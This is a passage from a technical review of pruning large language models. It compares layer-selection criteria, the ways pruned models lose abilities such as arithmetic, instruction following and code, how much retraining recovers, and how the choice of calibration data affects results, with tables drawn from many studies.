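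These correlations are weak evidence. With seven different models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of them does. There were often fewer than seven different models. In the worst case, one-shot deletion and Bayesian optimisation have identical results on every test, and so do greedy deletion and beam search. Each pair almost certainly deleted the same layers, which leaves five different models. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed and describe the correlations as general trends, not statistically rigorous results.

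When the margin was the objective, perplexity and accuracy agreed in all six sets, with a median correlation of 0.55. Selection could explain much of the contrast with the sets where perplexity was the objective. Every algorithm that minimises perplexity produces a model with low perplexity, so the remaining differences predict accuracy poorly, as among the top 1% in the calculation above. Models chosen by margin vary enormously in perplexity, so severely damaged models rank low on both measures. Perplexity may therefore be useful for rejecting badly damaged models even if it cannot pick the best of the good ones. Selection alone would weaken the correlation without making it negative, but with so few models the negative values could be due to chance.

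The study also used different calibration data for the two objectives, a flaw it acknowledges, so its results do not show whether the objective or the data caused the difference.

In one experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues kept the search and the measure of damage fixed and changed only the data. Accuracy on mathematics was 24.3% with general text and 36.1% with mathematical text, so data alone can make a large difference. The objective also matters. In the comparison by Hinostroza and colleagues described earlier, cosine similarity gave much higher accuracy than perplexity with the same mixture of data.

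Using the task in the objective does not prevent misranking either. With nine layers deleted from Qwen3, the candidate with the best margin averaged 53.3% accuracy, while one with a much worse margin averaged 60.6%. The difference on HellaSwag alone was almost 16 points, so BoolQ does not account for the gap. The candidate with the best margin had an average perplexity of about 54,000, against 61 for the other, so checking perplexity would have identified the better model.

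## Which abilities fail first and what retraining restores

A pruned model can lose one ability almost completely while its average score hardly falls. Which ability fails first depends partly on the testing method and the calibration text.

### Facts fail before perplexity rises

In an early study, *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested how well perplexity reflects what pruned models can do. They removed individual weights from Vicuna models using Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and did not retrain the models. They then ran the models on a set of tasks called LLM-KICK and counted a pruned model as matching the original if its score fell by no more than 5%.

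Perplexity showed no significant change until 45% to 60% of the weights were gone. Tasks that rely on stored knowledge failed much earlier:

| Task | Share of weights deleted before the model stopped matching |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, answered from memory | 20–25% |
| Open-ended conversation, graded by GPT-4 | about 25% |
| MMLU | 20–40% |
| Trivia questions, with relevant documents supplied | about 40% (7B model) or 50% (13B model) |

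Trivia accuracy began to drop significantly once more than 20% to 25% of the weights were deleted, and it collapsed as more were removed. Under the 2:4 pattern, no pruned model matched the original on any task.

When given a document, the model only has to find the answer in it, and it could still do that after losing many of the facts it had learned in training. Its summaries of news articles also lost little quality, although quality fell faster for long articles. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores declined more gradually than trivia scores because on MMLU the model chooses an answer instead of producing an exact one.

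A 13B Vicuna pruned to the size of the 7B version scored slightly lower on MMLU than the unpruned 7B model. The pruned model scored 46.3% with SparseGPT and 45.3% with Wanda, and the 7B model scored 46.7%.

### Instruction following and the form of the answer

In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) found that a different ability, instruction following, failed first. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ratios from 10% to 70%, using a gradient-based score to choose which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to remove. At 30%, the score on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to produce correctly structured data. Knowledge and reasoning declined roughly in proportion to the pruning ratio, with over half the original accuracy left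 at 50%. Language modelling, measured partly by perplexity, declined last.

The order in which abilities fail depends partly on how the benchmarks are scored. Most of the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can get 25% to 50% of the answers right by guessing, and one that keeps half its original accuracy may do little better than that.

The same paper's results for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B are less clear. With 30% removed and GSM8K problems as calibration data, the IFEval average fell from 76.4% to 54.6%, and the average of MMLU and ARC fell from 54.5% to 39.9%. Each drop is a little over a quarter of the original score. But guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and ARC, so the model lost half of its accuracy above chance. Garbled text can also score above zero on IFEval, because it can satisfy some instructions by accident, such as one to avoid commas.

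When Salim and colleagues calibrated on book text instead, arithmetic failed first. With 10% removed, the 3B model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.3% to 18.7%, while its IFEval average was still 70.2%.

They argue that much of the apparent loss of knowledge and skill is a failure to answer in the expected form, or to answer at all. A model that repeats the same phrase until it runs out of space gets no credit for a mathematics problem, even if it could have done the arithmetic. To measure this, they sorted GSM8K answers into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. They counted an answer as degenerate if it was repetitive enough to compress to under 30% of its length, or if a single three-word sequence filled more than half of it.

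The share of degenerate answers rose from 0.3% in the original 3B model to 27% at a pruning ratio of 50%. It depended on the calibration data, reaching 51% for models calibrated on book text and 10% for those calibrated on GSM8K. On IFEval, 50% to 70% of answers were degenerate at that ratio, whatever the calibration data.

Failures of form are common, but they don't account for most of the loss. At 50% pruning, they made up only about 30% of the wrong answers on GSM8K, and the rest were coherent. A degenerate answer can also contain bad arithmetic. In one example from the paper, the pruned model starts from 30, repeatedly adds 3, and gives the total as 9. The detector may also undercount failures of form, because it misses fluent answers that ignore the question.

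Shrestha and colleagues found further evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen and Llama models, deleting a single layer at certain depths sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics and code but left the text largely intact. When they deleted layer 24 of Mistral, the model rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its task scores did not drop. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen caused a specific loss in code, similar to the loss of arithmetic described earlier. The model made many more errors in matching brackets, which are enough to stop a program from running.

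### Choosing an answer and writing one

The scoring method can also hide a layer's importance. In the MMLU tests described earlier, many layers mattered only when the model had to write its answer. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that likelihood-based tests substantially underestimate how fragile compressed models are.

They found a similar pattern in mathematics. On MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, deleting a layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, the most damaging deletions lowered it by about 60 points. Answer format is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two benchmarks contain different problems and guessing gives about 20% accuracy on MathQA.

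They also tested the model on looking up a value in a supplied list of pairs. Only the first few layers mattered for this, and accuracy stayed near perfect when they deleted any later layer. This fits Jaiswal and colleagues' result that pruned models could still find answers in a document.

*From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) extends the comparison to reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. It tests two models built on Llama 3.1 8B on 17 tasks: Tulu 3, which follows instructions and answers directly, and a model with extra training on long worked solutions. Each pruned model was then retrained on the data used to fine-tune the original. The table shows how much of the original score was still lost after this retraining, averaged over four ways of choosing layers and two ways of narrowing them.

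| What was removed | Multiple choice (7 tasks) | Mostly short written answers and code (5 tasks) | Long reasoning (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, whole layers | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 20%, narrower layers | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| 40%, whole layers | 25% | 56% | 85% |
| 40%, narrower layers | 31% | 42% | 78% |

The multiple-choice losses are larger than they look, because guessing would average about 36% on those seven tasks. Removing layers eliminated 20% of the accuracy above chance at the lower pruning ratio and 48% at the higher ratio of 40%. That 48% loss is not far from the 56% loss on written answers.

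The fall in long reasoning is too large to explain this way. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the original reasoning model scored 71.8%. It scored 49% to 53% after losing a fifth of its layers, and under 5% after losing two fifths. With SliceGPT, which narrows the layers, it still scored 29% at the higher pruning ratio.

However, the researchers tested the reasoning model only on reasoning tasks and the instruction-following model only on the other tasks, so the results don't show whether reasoning models are more fragile or long reasoning is harder to preserve. Small errors compound over thousands of tokens, so the length of the reasoning alone could explain the difference.

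Even very good results on short answers may not carry over to long ones. SkipGPT keeps all the weights but skips some components for each token. When it skipped 60% of the computation, the instruction-following model lost only 4% of its average score on the written tasks, but the reasoning model scored zero on MATH-500 with just 20% skipped. The paper suggests that frequent changes in which components ran made training unstable.

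### Whether retraining makes the criterion irrelevant

The choice of which layers to remove would hardly matter if retraining could repair any damage from pruning. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by removing layers in three ways and then fine-tuning each model for up to ten epochs (passes through the data) on the benchmark's own training set. The table shows scores averaged over eight benchmarks, where 0 is the score from guessing and 100 is perfect.

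| Layers deleted | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine similarity | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | about 45 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

At a 25% pruning ratio, retraining almost eliminated the difference between models whose layers were chosen by accuracy and those whose layers were chosen by cosine similarity. Random deletion scored 45, calculated from the individual benchmark results, which is 15 points below the other two methods. Hinostroza and colleagues are therefore generous in describing it as competitive at this ratio. On MMLU, random deletion reached only 34.6% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for choosing layers by accuracy.

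At 50%, the choice of layers clearly mattered. MMLU accounts for nearly half of the 11-point difference between the model pruned by accuracy and the one pruned by cosine similarity. The first scored 55.6% on MMLU before retraining and 55.5% afterwards, while the second stayed close to guessing, at 26.1%. Retraining could not restore the ability that pruning by accuracy had preserved.

Hinostroza and colleagues chose each model's best epoch using the test set, which inflates the reported scores. They acknowledge this and argue that it does not change the conclusion. They are probably right about the large differences at 50%, since every method had the same advantage, but a difference of 0.9 points at 25% is too small to interpret.

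Fine-tuning taught the models the tasks as well as repairing damage. After losing a quarter of its layers, the retrained model scored 82.1% on Winogrande, while the unpruned model scored 73.6% without fine-tuning. Measuring recovery fairly would require comparing the pruned model with an unpruned one given the same fine-tuning. All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, so the near-tie at 25% may not hold for written answers.

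The results in *From LLMs to LRMs* suggest that it does not. These are the average scores after retraining, with 20% of the layers removed:

| Criterion | Mostly short written answers and code | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 62.4% | 35.7% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 19.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 49.4% | 20.3% |
| Perplexity, greedy deletion | 49.1% | 19.9% |
| Perplexity, one-shot deletion | 37.8% | 20.5% |

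The gap was widest on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where the model pruned with the gradient criterion scored 80.6% and the one pruned with one-shot perplexity scored 42.8%. On long reasoning, the models pruned with the four criteria had similar scores because all of them did badly. Similar scores after retraining can therefore mean that none of the criteria preserved the ability.

Retraining can also change which pruned model is best. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned NVIDIA's 15-billion-weight Nemotron-4 to about half its size. Immediately after pruning, a version with fewer and narrower layers had a lower loss than one with only narrower layers. After about 200 training steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, the version with only narrower layers had the lower loss. Pruning in stages and rescoring after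 each stage also gave a lower loss at first, but this advantage disappeared with retraining.

They saw the same instability when they compared 15 candidate designs for an 8-billion-weight model. The ranking changed considerably during the first 300 steps of retraining and then settled, so they recommend briefly retraining all the candidates before choosing one. Retraining does not always change the ranking, though. When they compared two ways of combining activations into a score, the one that was better before retraining was still better afterwards.

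### What retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues examined how much of a pruned model's ability a user with a single GPU could recover. They removed 25% of the layers and trained the pruned model on the original model's answers to a large set of prompts. This worked much better than training on the answers supplied with the datasets. A Llama 3.1 8B model pruned by cosine similarity regained 91.4% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, about 26 points more than with the supplied answers. On tasks that required writing, it regained only 63.4%. Adding reinforcement learning helped little.

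They then gave the models a better chance by training all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, again with solutions written by the original models. The best GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Unpruned | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Before this training, the pruned Llama and Qwen models scored 0.9% and 2.1%, so both recovered a great deal. But all three remained well below the originals, even though the training matched the test. Part of the remaining loss was in basic arithmetic. On problems that required only a single-digit answer, Llama fell from 60% to 50% even after retraining on general instructions. Pruned models also continued to write code with undefined variables and unbalanced brackets.

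Performance after pruning also depends on the data used for calibration and retraining. *From LLMs to LRMs* compares several datasets with 20% of the model removed. The data originally used to fine-tune the model worked best. With general text or ordinary instruction data, scores on difficult tasks were close to zero, although scores on easier benchmarks were fairly well preserved.

Salim and colleagues separated pruning from retraining in the 3B model. They trained the pruned models to imitate a larger one, using general instructions, GSM8K problems or a mixture. General instructions raised the overall average by 1.0 percentage point, the mixture by 0.9 and GSM8K by 0.5, though the GSM8K gain was not statistically significant. They conclude that task data is best for choosing what to prune and instruction data for retraining.

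Most of the improvement was in following instructions, which roughly tests their claim about the form of answers. When 40% of the model was removed using GSM8K for calibration, training on general instructions raised the IFEval average from 37.7% to 47.4% but left GSM8K accuracy at 37%. If the model had mainly lost the ability to respond properly, its GSM8K score should have risen too. However, probably few of this model's GSM8K answers were degenerate, since only 10% were degenerate even with half the model removed.

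They also tested whether it helps to use the same loss for pruning and retraining, trying next-token loss and a distillation loss in each stage. A pruning score based on next-token loss estimates how much pruning will raise that loss, so it might suit a model that will be retrained on the same loss. Average accuracy was 38.7% when the losses matched and 39.3% when they did not, and GSM8K accuracy was 7.5% in both cases.

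This result is weak evidence about longer retraining, because the retraining here barely changed the models. With 10% of the model pruned using next-token loss, GSM8K accuracy was 18.7% before retraining, 18.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.1% after distillation. The experiment used only 2.5 million tokens, while NVIDIA has used tens of billions to retrain its pruned models.

### How NVIDIA chose layers

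In NVIDIA's Minitron work, Muralidharan and colleagues removed 16 of Nemotron-4's 32 layers, choosing them by perplexity in one version and by cosine similarity in another, then retrained both versions on 1.8 billion tokens. The losses were 2.155 for perplexity and 2.177 for cosine similarity, a difference of about 2% in perplexity. Because perplexity was also effectively the measure of success, the comparison doesn't show which selection was better for any task. A version with narrower layers had a lower loss than both, at 2.049, and the first Minitron models NVIDIA released kept all 32 layers.

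In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the effects on loss and accuracy. Removing scattered layers, chosen by their individual importance, gave a lower validation loss than removing a continuous block. But accuracy on Winogrande was 50%, the same as guessing, after the scattered layers were removed, and 59.5% after layers 16 to 31 were removed. The gap persisted during retraining. The researchers concluded that loss did not identify the most accurate model, and chose to remove the block that reduced Winogrande accuracy least.

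Validation loss and task accuracy thus led to different choices, but the two sets also differed in whether the layers were adjacent. The comparison does not separate these causes. Winogrande is also a narrow basis for choosing layers in a general-purpose model, as the results after 94 billion tokens of distillation suggest:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Half the layers removed | Narrower layers |
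|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 77.3% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| MMLU | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.3% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |

The two pruned models have the same number of weights and similar scores on Winogrande and MMLU, but the one with fewer layers lost almost two thirds of its GSM8K accuracy. It ran on average 2.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.8 times for the narrower model.

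Shrestha and colleagues later used their own instruction data to fine-tune the model with fewer layers that NVIDIA had released, and it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K. It scored about 13% on the short arithmetic problems, against 58% for Llama 3.1 8B, and their fine-tuning did not restore its arithmetic ability. They treat this as suggestive evidence, because NVIDIA's pruning and training differed from theirs in many ways.

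More targeted training restored much more of the lost ability. After the 94 billion tokens of retraining, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA fine-tuned both pruned models on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and finally on preferences between answers. The model with fewer layers then scored 71.1% on the GSM8K mathematics test and the narrower one 79.8%, compared with 83.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Programming recovered less, with HumanEval scores of 42.7% and 47.0% against 72.6% for Llama.

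NVIDIA saw a similar pattern the following year in Nemotron-H 8B, a different kind of model that combines attention with Mamba layers (*Minitron-SSM*, 2025). The team measured the KL divergence caused by removing each layer, deleted between 4 and 26 of the layers with the lowest values, and retrained on 126 billion tokens. Performance on knowledge benchmarks was largely unaffected, but performance on mathematics and coding declined significantly.

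## Calibrating on examples of the target task

The simplest way to make a criterion reflect the target task is to keep its formula and change the calibration data. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to process some text anyway. In the Llama 3.2 3B experiments described earlier, the pruned model kept far more of its arithmetic ability when the calibration data was GSM8K problems instead of book text.

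### General text or task text

SparseGPT and Wanda both used general text for calibration, and their developers focused on the algorithms rather than comparing datasets. According to *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Williams and Aletras showed in 2024 that the choice of calibration text can change a compressed model's accuracy, especially when the model is compressed by pruning. Bandari and colleagues questioned whether C4 was the best default. Ji and colleagues, in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (2025), favoured text that resembles the model's own training data.

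That advice conflicts with calibrating on the task. Scores averaged over training text favour parts with many uses over a part needed mainly for arithmetic. This suits someone who doesn't know what the pruned model will be used for, but someone with a single task would rather lose the abilities that task doesn't need.

In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. In each layer, they looked for the set of experts that best reproduced the layer's original output on 64 calibration examples, and deleted the rest.

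| Calibration data | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| A private, broad Chinese corpus | 40.5% | 61.1% |

Salim and colleagues say this agrees with Ji and colleagues, since C4 has a slightly higher average than MATH. But mathematical text gave the best result on the mathematics test, and a user who needs the model only for mathematics would care about that result. Every pruned model beat the unpruned one on both tests, so the table is weak evidence for either side about which data protects an ability from damage.

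### Combining general and task scores

Tian and colleagues try to satisfy both aims by scoring each weight twice, once with general text and once with task examples. They then sort the channels, which are the inputs to a weight matrix, by how active each one is on the two kinds of text. For channel $j$ they compute

$$\Delta_j = \|x_j^{(G)}\|_2 - \|x_j^{(T)}\|_2$$

where the first norm comes from general text and the second from task text. A threshold $\alpha$ separates three groups. The published definition gives the shared and task-only groups the same range, evidently by mistake, but the explanation that follows it implies this rule:

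| Group | Condition | Score of a weight in the group |
|---|---|---|
| General-only | $\Delta_j > \alpha$ | $s^G$, the score on general text |
| Shared | $-\alpha \le \Delta_j \le \alpha$ | $s^G + s^T$ |
| Task-only | $\Delta_j < -\alpha$ | $s^T$, the score on task text |

The pruner then deletes the weights with the lowest combined scores. Adding the two scores roughly doubles the importance of shared channels. Tian and colleagues intend this because these channels serve both purposes.

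They tested the method on Qwen3 32B with Wanda as the underlying criterion. The general text was 128 samples of C4, and the task text was 128 questions from the training sets of MMLU, ARC and MedQA, a medical licensing exam.

| Share deleted | Method | WikiText perplexity | MMLU | MedQA | ARC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unpruned model | 6.45 | 80.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
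| 50% | Wanda | 8.38 | 76.9% | 69.1% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| 50% | Combined scores | 8.45 | 76.6% | 70.2% | 58.4% | 68.4% |
| 75% | Wanda | 23.7 | 41.6% | 31.3% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| 75% | Combined scores | 28.5 | 43.1% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

At 50%, the combined scores recovered about one point of the five that Wanda lost, and MMLU fell slightly. Under the 2:4 pattern, the gain was only 0.3 points.

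The gain is small partly because the method differs less than it appears to from running Wanda on an equal mixture of general and task text. Tian and colleagues use the square of Wanda's score, so ranking weights by $s^G + s^T$ gives the same result as running Wanda on that mixture. Their combined score always lies between half of $s^G + s^T$ and the whole of it, because $s^G$ is the larger score in a general-only channel and $s^T$ is the larger in a task-only channel. The method also fully protects weights that only general text uses, which leaves less room for weights the task needs.

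The grouping can even work against the task by lowering a weight's score when the task uses its channel more. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the value that gave the best MedQA accuracy, and a channel has a norm of 1.00 on general text. If its norm on task text is 1.15, the channel is classed as shared, and a weight of 1 scores $1.00 + 1.32 = 2.32$. If the task norm rises to 1.25, the channel is classed as task-only, and the score drops to 1.56.

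There may also have been little to gain on these tests, because they were all multiple choice, which tends to survive pruning better than written answers, and because the "task" data was a mixture that included MMLU's 57 subjects. Tian and colleagues did not run Wanda on task examples alone or on a simple mixture, so their results don't show whether sorting the channels improves on changing the data alone.

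### When task data repairs the damage

*Damage Predicts Recovery*, the September 2026 study of financial tasks, tests the calibration data separately from the pruning method. It compares WikiText, C4 and FinMix, a collection of training examples from ten financial benchmarks in the same format as the tests, using about 260,000 tokens of each. Six of the benchmarks are classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and three contain numerical questions about reports and tables. The tenth is a financial exam, which the study groups with the numerical questions.

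When WikiText was the calibration data, pruning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy most on the numerical questions. Pruning with Wanda, which kept four of every eight consecutive weights, lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 6.7% on FinQA, where each question requires several calculations from a financial report. On a conversational version of FinQA, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 16.6%. Pruning also left many answers unfinished at the limit of 2,048 tokens. The unpruned model usually reached that limit on fewer than 4% of questions, while the most damaged pruned model reached it on about 45%.

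Perplexity ranked the compressed models correctly for classification but not for numerical questions. The ranking errors all involved quantized models. For example, GPTQ had a better perplexity than AWQ, another four-bit method (7.49 against 7.62), but a worse numerical score (57.2% against 61.0%). Perplexity put the two pruned models in the right order, but it did not show that one of them could barely answer FinQA questions.

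Replacing WikiText with C4 slightly raised scores on some tasks and slightly lowered them on others. FinMix helped much more after pruning. The table shows how many percentage points were lost when calibrating on WikiText and how many were regained by switching to FinMix. SparseGPT removed half the weights without a fixed pattern.

| Model | Method | Numerical: lost | Numerical: regained | Classification: lost | Classification: regained |
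|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SparseGPT | 18.3 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda | 40.8 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | SparseGPT | 21.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Wanda | 22.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SparseGPT | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wanda | 11.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Quantization did little damage in most cases, and in those cases the choice of calibration data hardly mattered. Across the two 8B models, greater damage tended to come with greater recovery (rank correlation 0.74). The study concludes that a user should first measure the damage on the task and build a special calibration set only if the damage is large.

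Part of that correlation is automatic, because damage and recovery are both calculated by subtracting the same WikiText-calibrated score. If that score is low by chance, both look larger. But chance cannot explain the gains after pruning. When the researchers repeated the pruning with three different samples of WikiText, FinMix did better in all 36 comparisons.

Calibrating on the target task may also recover little accuracy even when pruning has caused a large loss. FinMix restored about half of the numerical accuracy that the 8B models lost when pruned with SparseGPT, but only a fifth to a quarter of what they lost with Wanda. Tian and colleagues likewise gained only 1.4 points at a 75% pruning ratio, where pruning with Wanda had caused a 38-point loss. SparseGPT may benefit more because it also uses the calibration data to adjust the surviving weights, whereas Wanda uses it only to rank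 weights for removal.

Calibrating on FinMix mostly restored answers the original model could already give. On FinQA and its conversational version, it corrected 48% of the errors that SparseGPT had introduced, but only 16% of those the unpruned model also made. Since FinMix differs from WikiText in both subject and format, the study can't show which difference helped.

### Matching the language but not the task

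Calibration text can resemble the target in one respect but lack what the task requires. In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) pruned half the weights of Llama 3 8B and the multilingual model Aya 23 8B, calibrating each time on web text in one of seven languages. They tested each pruned model in several languages.

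Calibrating in the target language nearly always gave the lowest perplexity. For Llama pruned with SparseGPT, perplexity on Arabic text was 17.2 with Arabic calibration and 34.4 with English. On downstream tasks, the target language gave the best result in only 26 of 50 comparisons (18 of 25 with SparseGPT and 8 of 25 with Wanda). Choosing at random among seven languages would give the best result in about 4 of 25, so matching the language still helped, more clearly with SparseGPT.

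Changing the calibration language did not restore factual recall. On MKQA, a test of open questions, Llama's English score fell from 38.3 to between 18.0 and 20.3, whichever language and pruning method Kurz and colleagues used. They suggest that pruning keeps strong features specific to a language but loses subtler ones, shared by all languages, that support knowledge and reasoning. A model needs German to predict German web text, but it can predict much of that text without recalling a particular fact.

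The gpt-oss-20b experiments are partly consistent with this. With moderate pruning, calibrating on English text remained competitive across seven test languages. With heavier pruning, accuracy in the other languages fell faster, so Salim and colleagues recommend checking the final model in the target language.

### Specifying language, domain and task

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, describe the intended use along three dimensions. A user might want a model for German (the language), education (the domain) and question answering (the task). Their method, Cus-Prun, works as follows:

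1. Build a set of documents for each dimension. The German set covers many domains and tasks, the education set many languages and tasks, and so on.
2. Remove each neuron, here a row or column of a weight matrix, and measure how far the layer's output moves on each document.
3. For each dimension, list the neurons that have little effect on any of its documents.
4. Delete only the neurons that appear on all three lists.

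The rule keeps a neuron if it is important for German, education or question answering, so it errs towards keeping neurons. Users also don't have to find documents that match all three requirements at once. In their first experiments, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 50 documents for each dimension. After they removed 25% of Llama 3 8B, the model kept 92% of its original score on summarising Korean legal texts, 83% on English medical questions and 94% on judging the sentiment of Chinese product reviews.

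They also compared Cus-Prun with three general-purpose methods at the same pruning ratio, without retraining. These are average scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Test group | Unpruned | Cus-Prun | Best general-purpose method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several languages | 46.7 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| Several domains | 59.8 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Several tasks | 57.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| General ability | 64.1 | 51.4 | 22.3 |

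The one win for a general-purpose method came from LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of connected weights according to their gradients.

These results don't establish that the target data caused Cus-Prun's lead. If it had, the lead should be largest on the specialised tests, but it is largest on general ability, at 29 points. Two of the competing methods also prune differently. ShortGPT works much more coarsely, removing whole layers, and SliceGPT replaces each matrix with a smaller one. Cus-Prun removes single neurons, which probably accounts for much of its lead. A fair test of the data would be to calibrate Cus-Prun on general text instead.

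### A reasoning model's own writing

Calibration data can also differ from the text a model mostly processes in use. A reasoning model writes far more text than it reads, so most of its computation goes into processing its own text. *OBC-Prune* (2026) argues that C4 resembles prompts much more than it resembles the model's reasoning. If so, scores computed on C4 mostly measure computation that the model doesn't perform while it reasons.

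One remedy is to let the unpruned model solve problems and use its written reasoning as the calibration data. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) takes this approach, and *OBC-Prune* reports that it recovers much of the accuracy lost by calibrating on general text.

*Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested which reasoning makes the best calibration data by having a model answer the same questions several times and sorting the answers by correctness and length. Correct solutions worked better than incorrect ones, although the incorrect ones were still useful. Among the correct solutions, those of moderate length worked best. Very short ones leave out intermediate steps, and very long ones contain a lot of unnecessary text.

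The model's reasoning also changes during pruning. A different paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), reports that accuracy fell steeply at a pruning ratio of about 40% when all the calibration reasoning came from the original model. By then, the pruned model was writing differently, so the old text no longer represented what it had to compute. The paper's method has the partly pruned model solve the same problems again at set stages and recomputes the scores from the new solutions. However, a badly damaged model may supply bad reasoning, which would then guide the next round of deletions.

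### Experts that seem unused

In mixture-of-experts models, the calibration text determines which parts of the model run. A component called the router selects the experts for each token and weights their outputs before the layer adds them up. An expert that mainly handles code may receive almost no tokens from ordinary web text.

Frequency scoring counts the calibration tokens that the router sends to each expert and deletes the experts with the lowest counts. Suppose the calibration text has 10,000 tokens. Expert A processes 2,000 of them and adds a vector of length 0.5 to the layer's output for each. Expert B processes only 40, but adds a vector of length 3 for each. Frequency scoring ignores these lengths, so it deletes B. If the calibration text were code, B might process 3,000 tokens and be kept.

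Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, propose a score that ignores how often the router chooses an expert:

$$\text{score of expert } j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t=1}^{n_j} w_{j,t}\,\|f_{j,t}\|_2$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of calibration tokens that expert $j$ processes, $f_{j,t}$ is its output for the $t$-th of these tokens, and $w_{j,t}$ is the weight that the router gives this output. In the example, A scores 0.5 and B scores 3, so REAP deletes A.

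REAP still needs suitable calibration data. It scores B on 40 tokens of web text, and B may behave very differently on code. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 instead of programming examples, code accuracy collapsed across the methods they compared, and several models wrote incoherent text and scored 0%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was slightly higher with C4, so someone who checked only those questions would have chosen C4 despite the loss of programming ability.

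With data from the relevant domain, REAP preserved most abilities after deleting half the experts:

| Model | Test | Unpruned | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Code | 55.8 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Creative writing | 81.1 | 67.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | Mathematics | 88.7 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Code | 58.0 | 30.8 | 51.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Creative writing | 83.9 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
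| GLM-4.5-Air | Mathematics | 88.2 | 61.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Code | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Code | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |

Frequency scoring failed almost completely on the two largest models even with suitable data, so the criterion matters too. With REAP, Kimi K2's score on tasks that require several rounds of tool use still fell from 35.5 to 16.4, although the calibration data included tool-use examples.

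*OMP-MoE* reports similar results with its own method on Qwen3 30B. With half the experts deleted using mathematical text as calibration data, the model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the full model. With code as calibration data, the pruned model scored 89.6% on HumanEval, compared with 93.3% for the full model.

The choice of calibration data does not always make much difference. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) keeps eight experts per layer and turns them into an ordinary feed-forward network. Changing the domain of the calibration text replaced 22% to 30% of the chosen experts, but when about a quarter of them changed, final accuracy moved by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The tests were common multiple-choice benchmarks, so the effect on code or written mathematics could be larger.

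### A coding model with half its experts

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) pruned two recent models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, using a calibration set of 70% code and 30% general text. After REAP deleted half of Qwen's experts, the model solved 89.6% of the HumanEval+ programming problems, compared with 89.0% before. Its score on MBPP+, another set of programming problems, fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, a statistically significant loss. Its perplexity rose only 2% on code but more than doubled on general chat.

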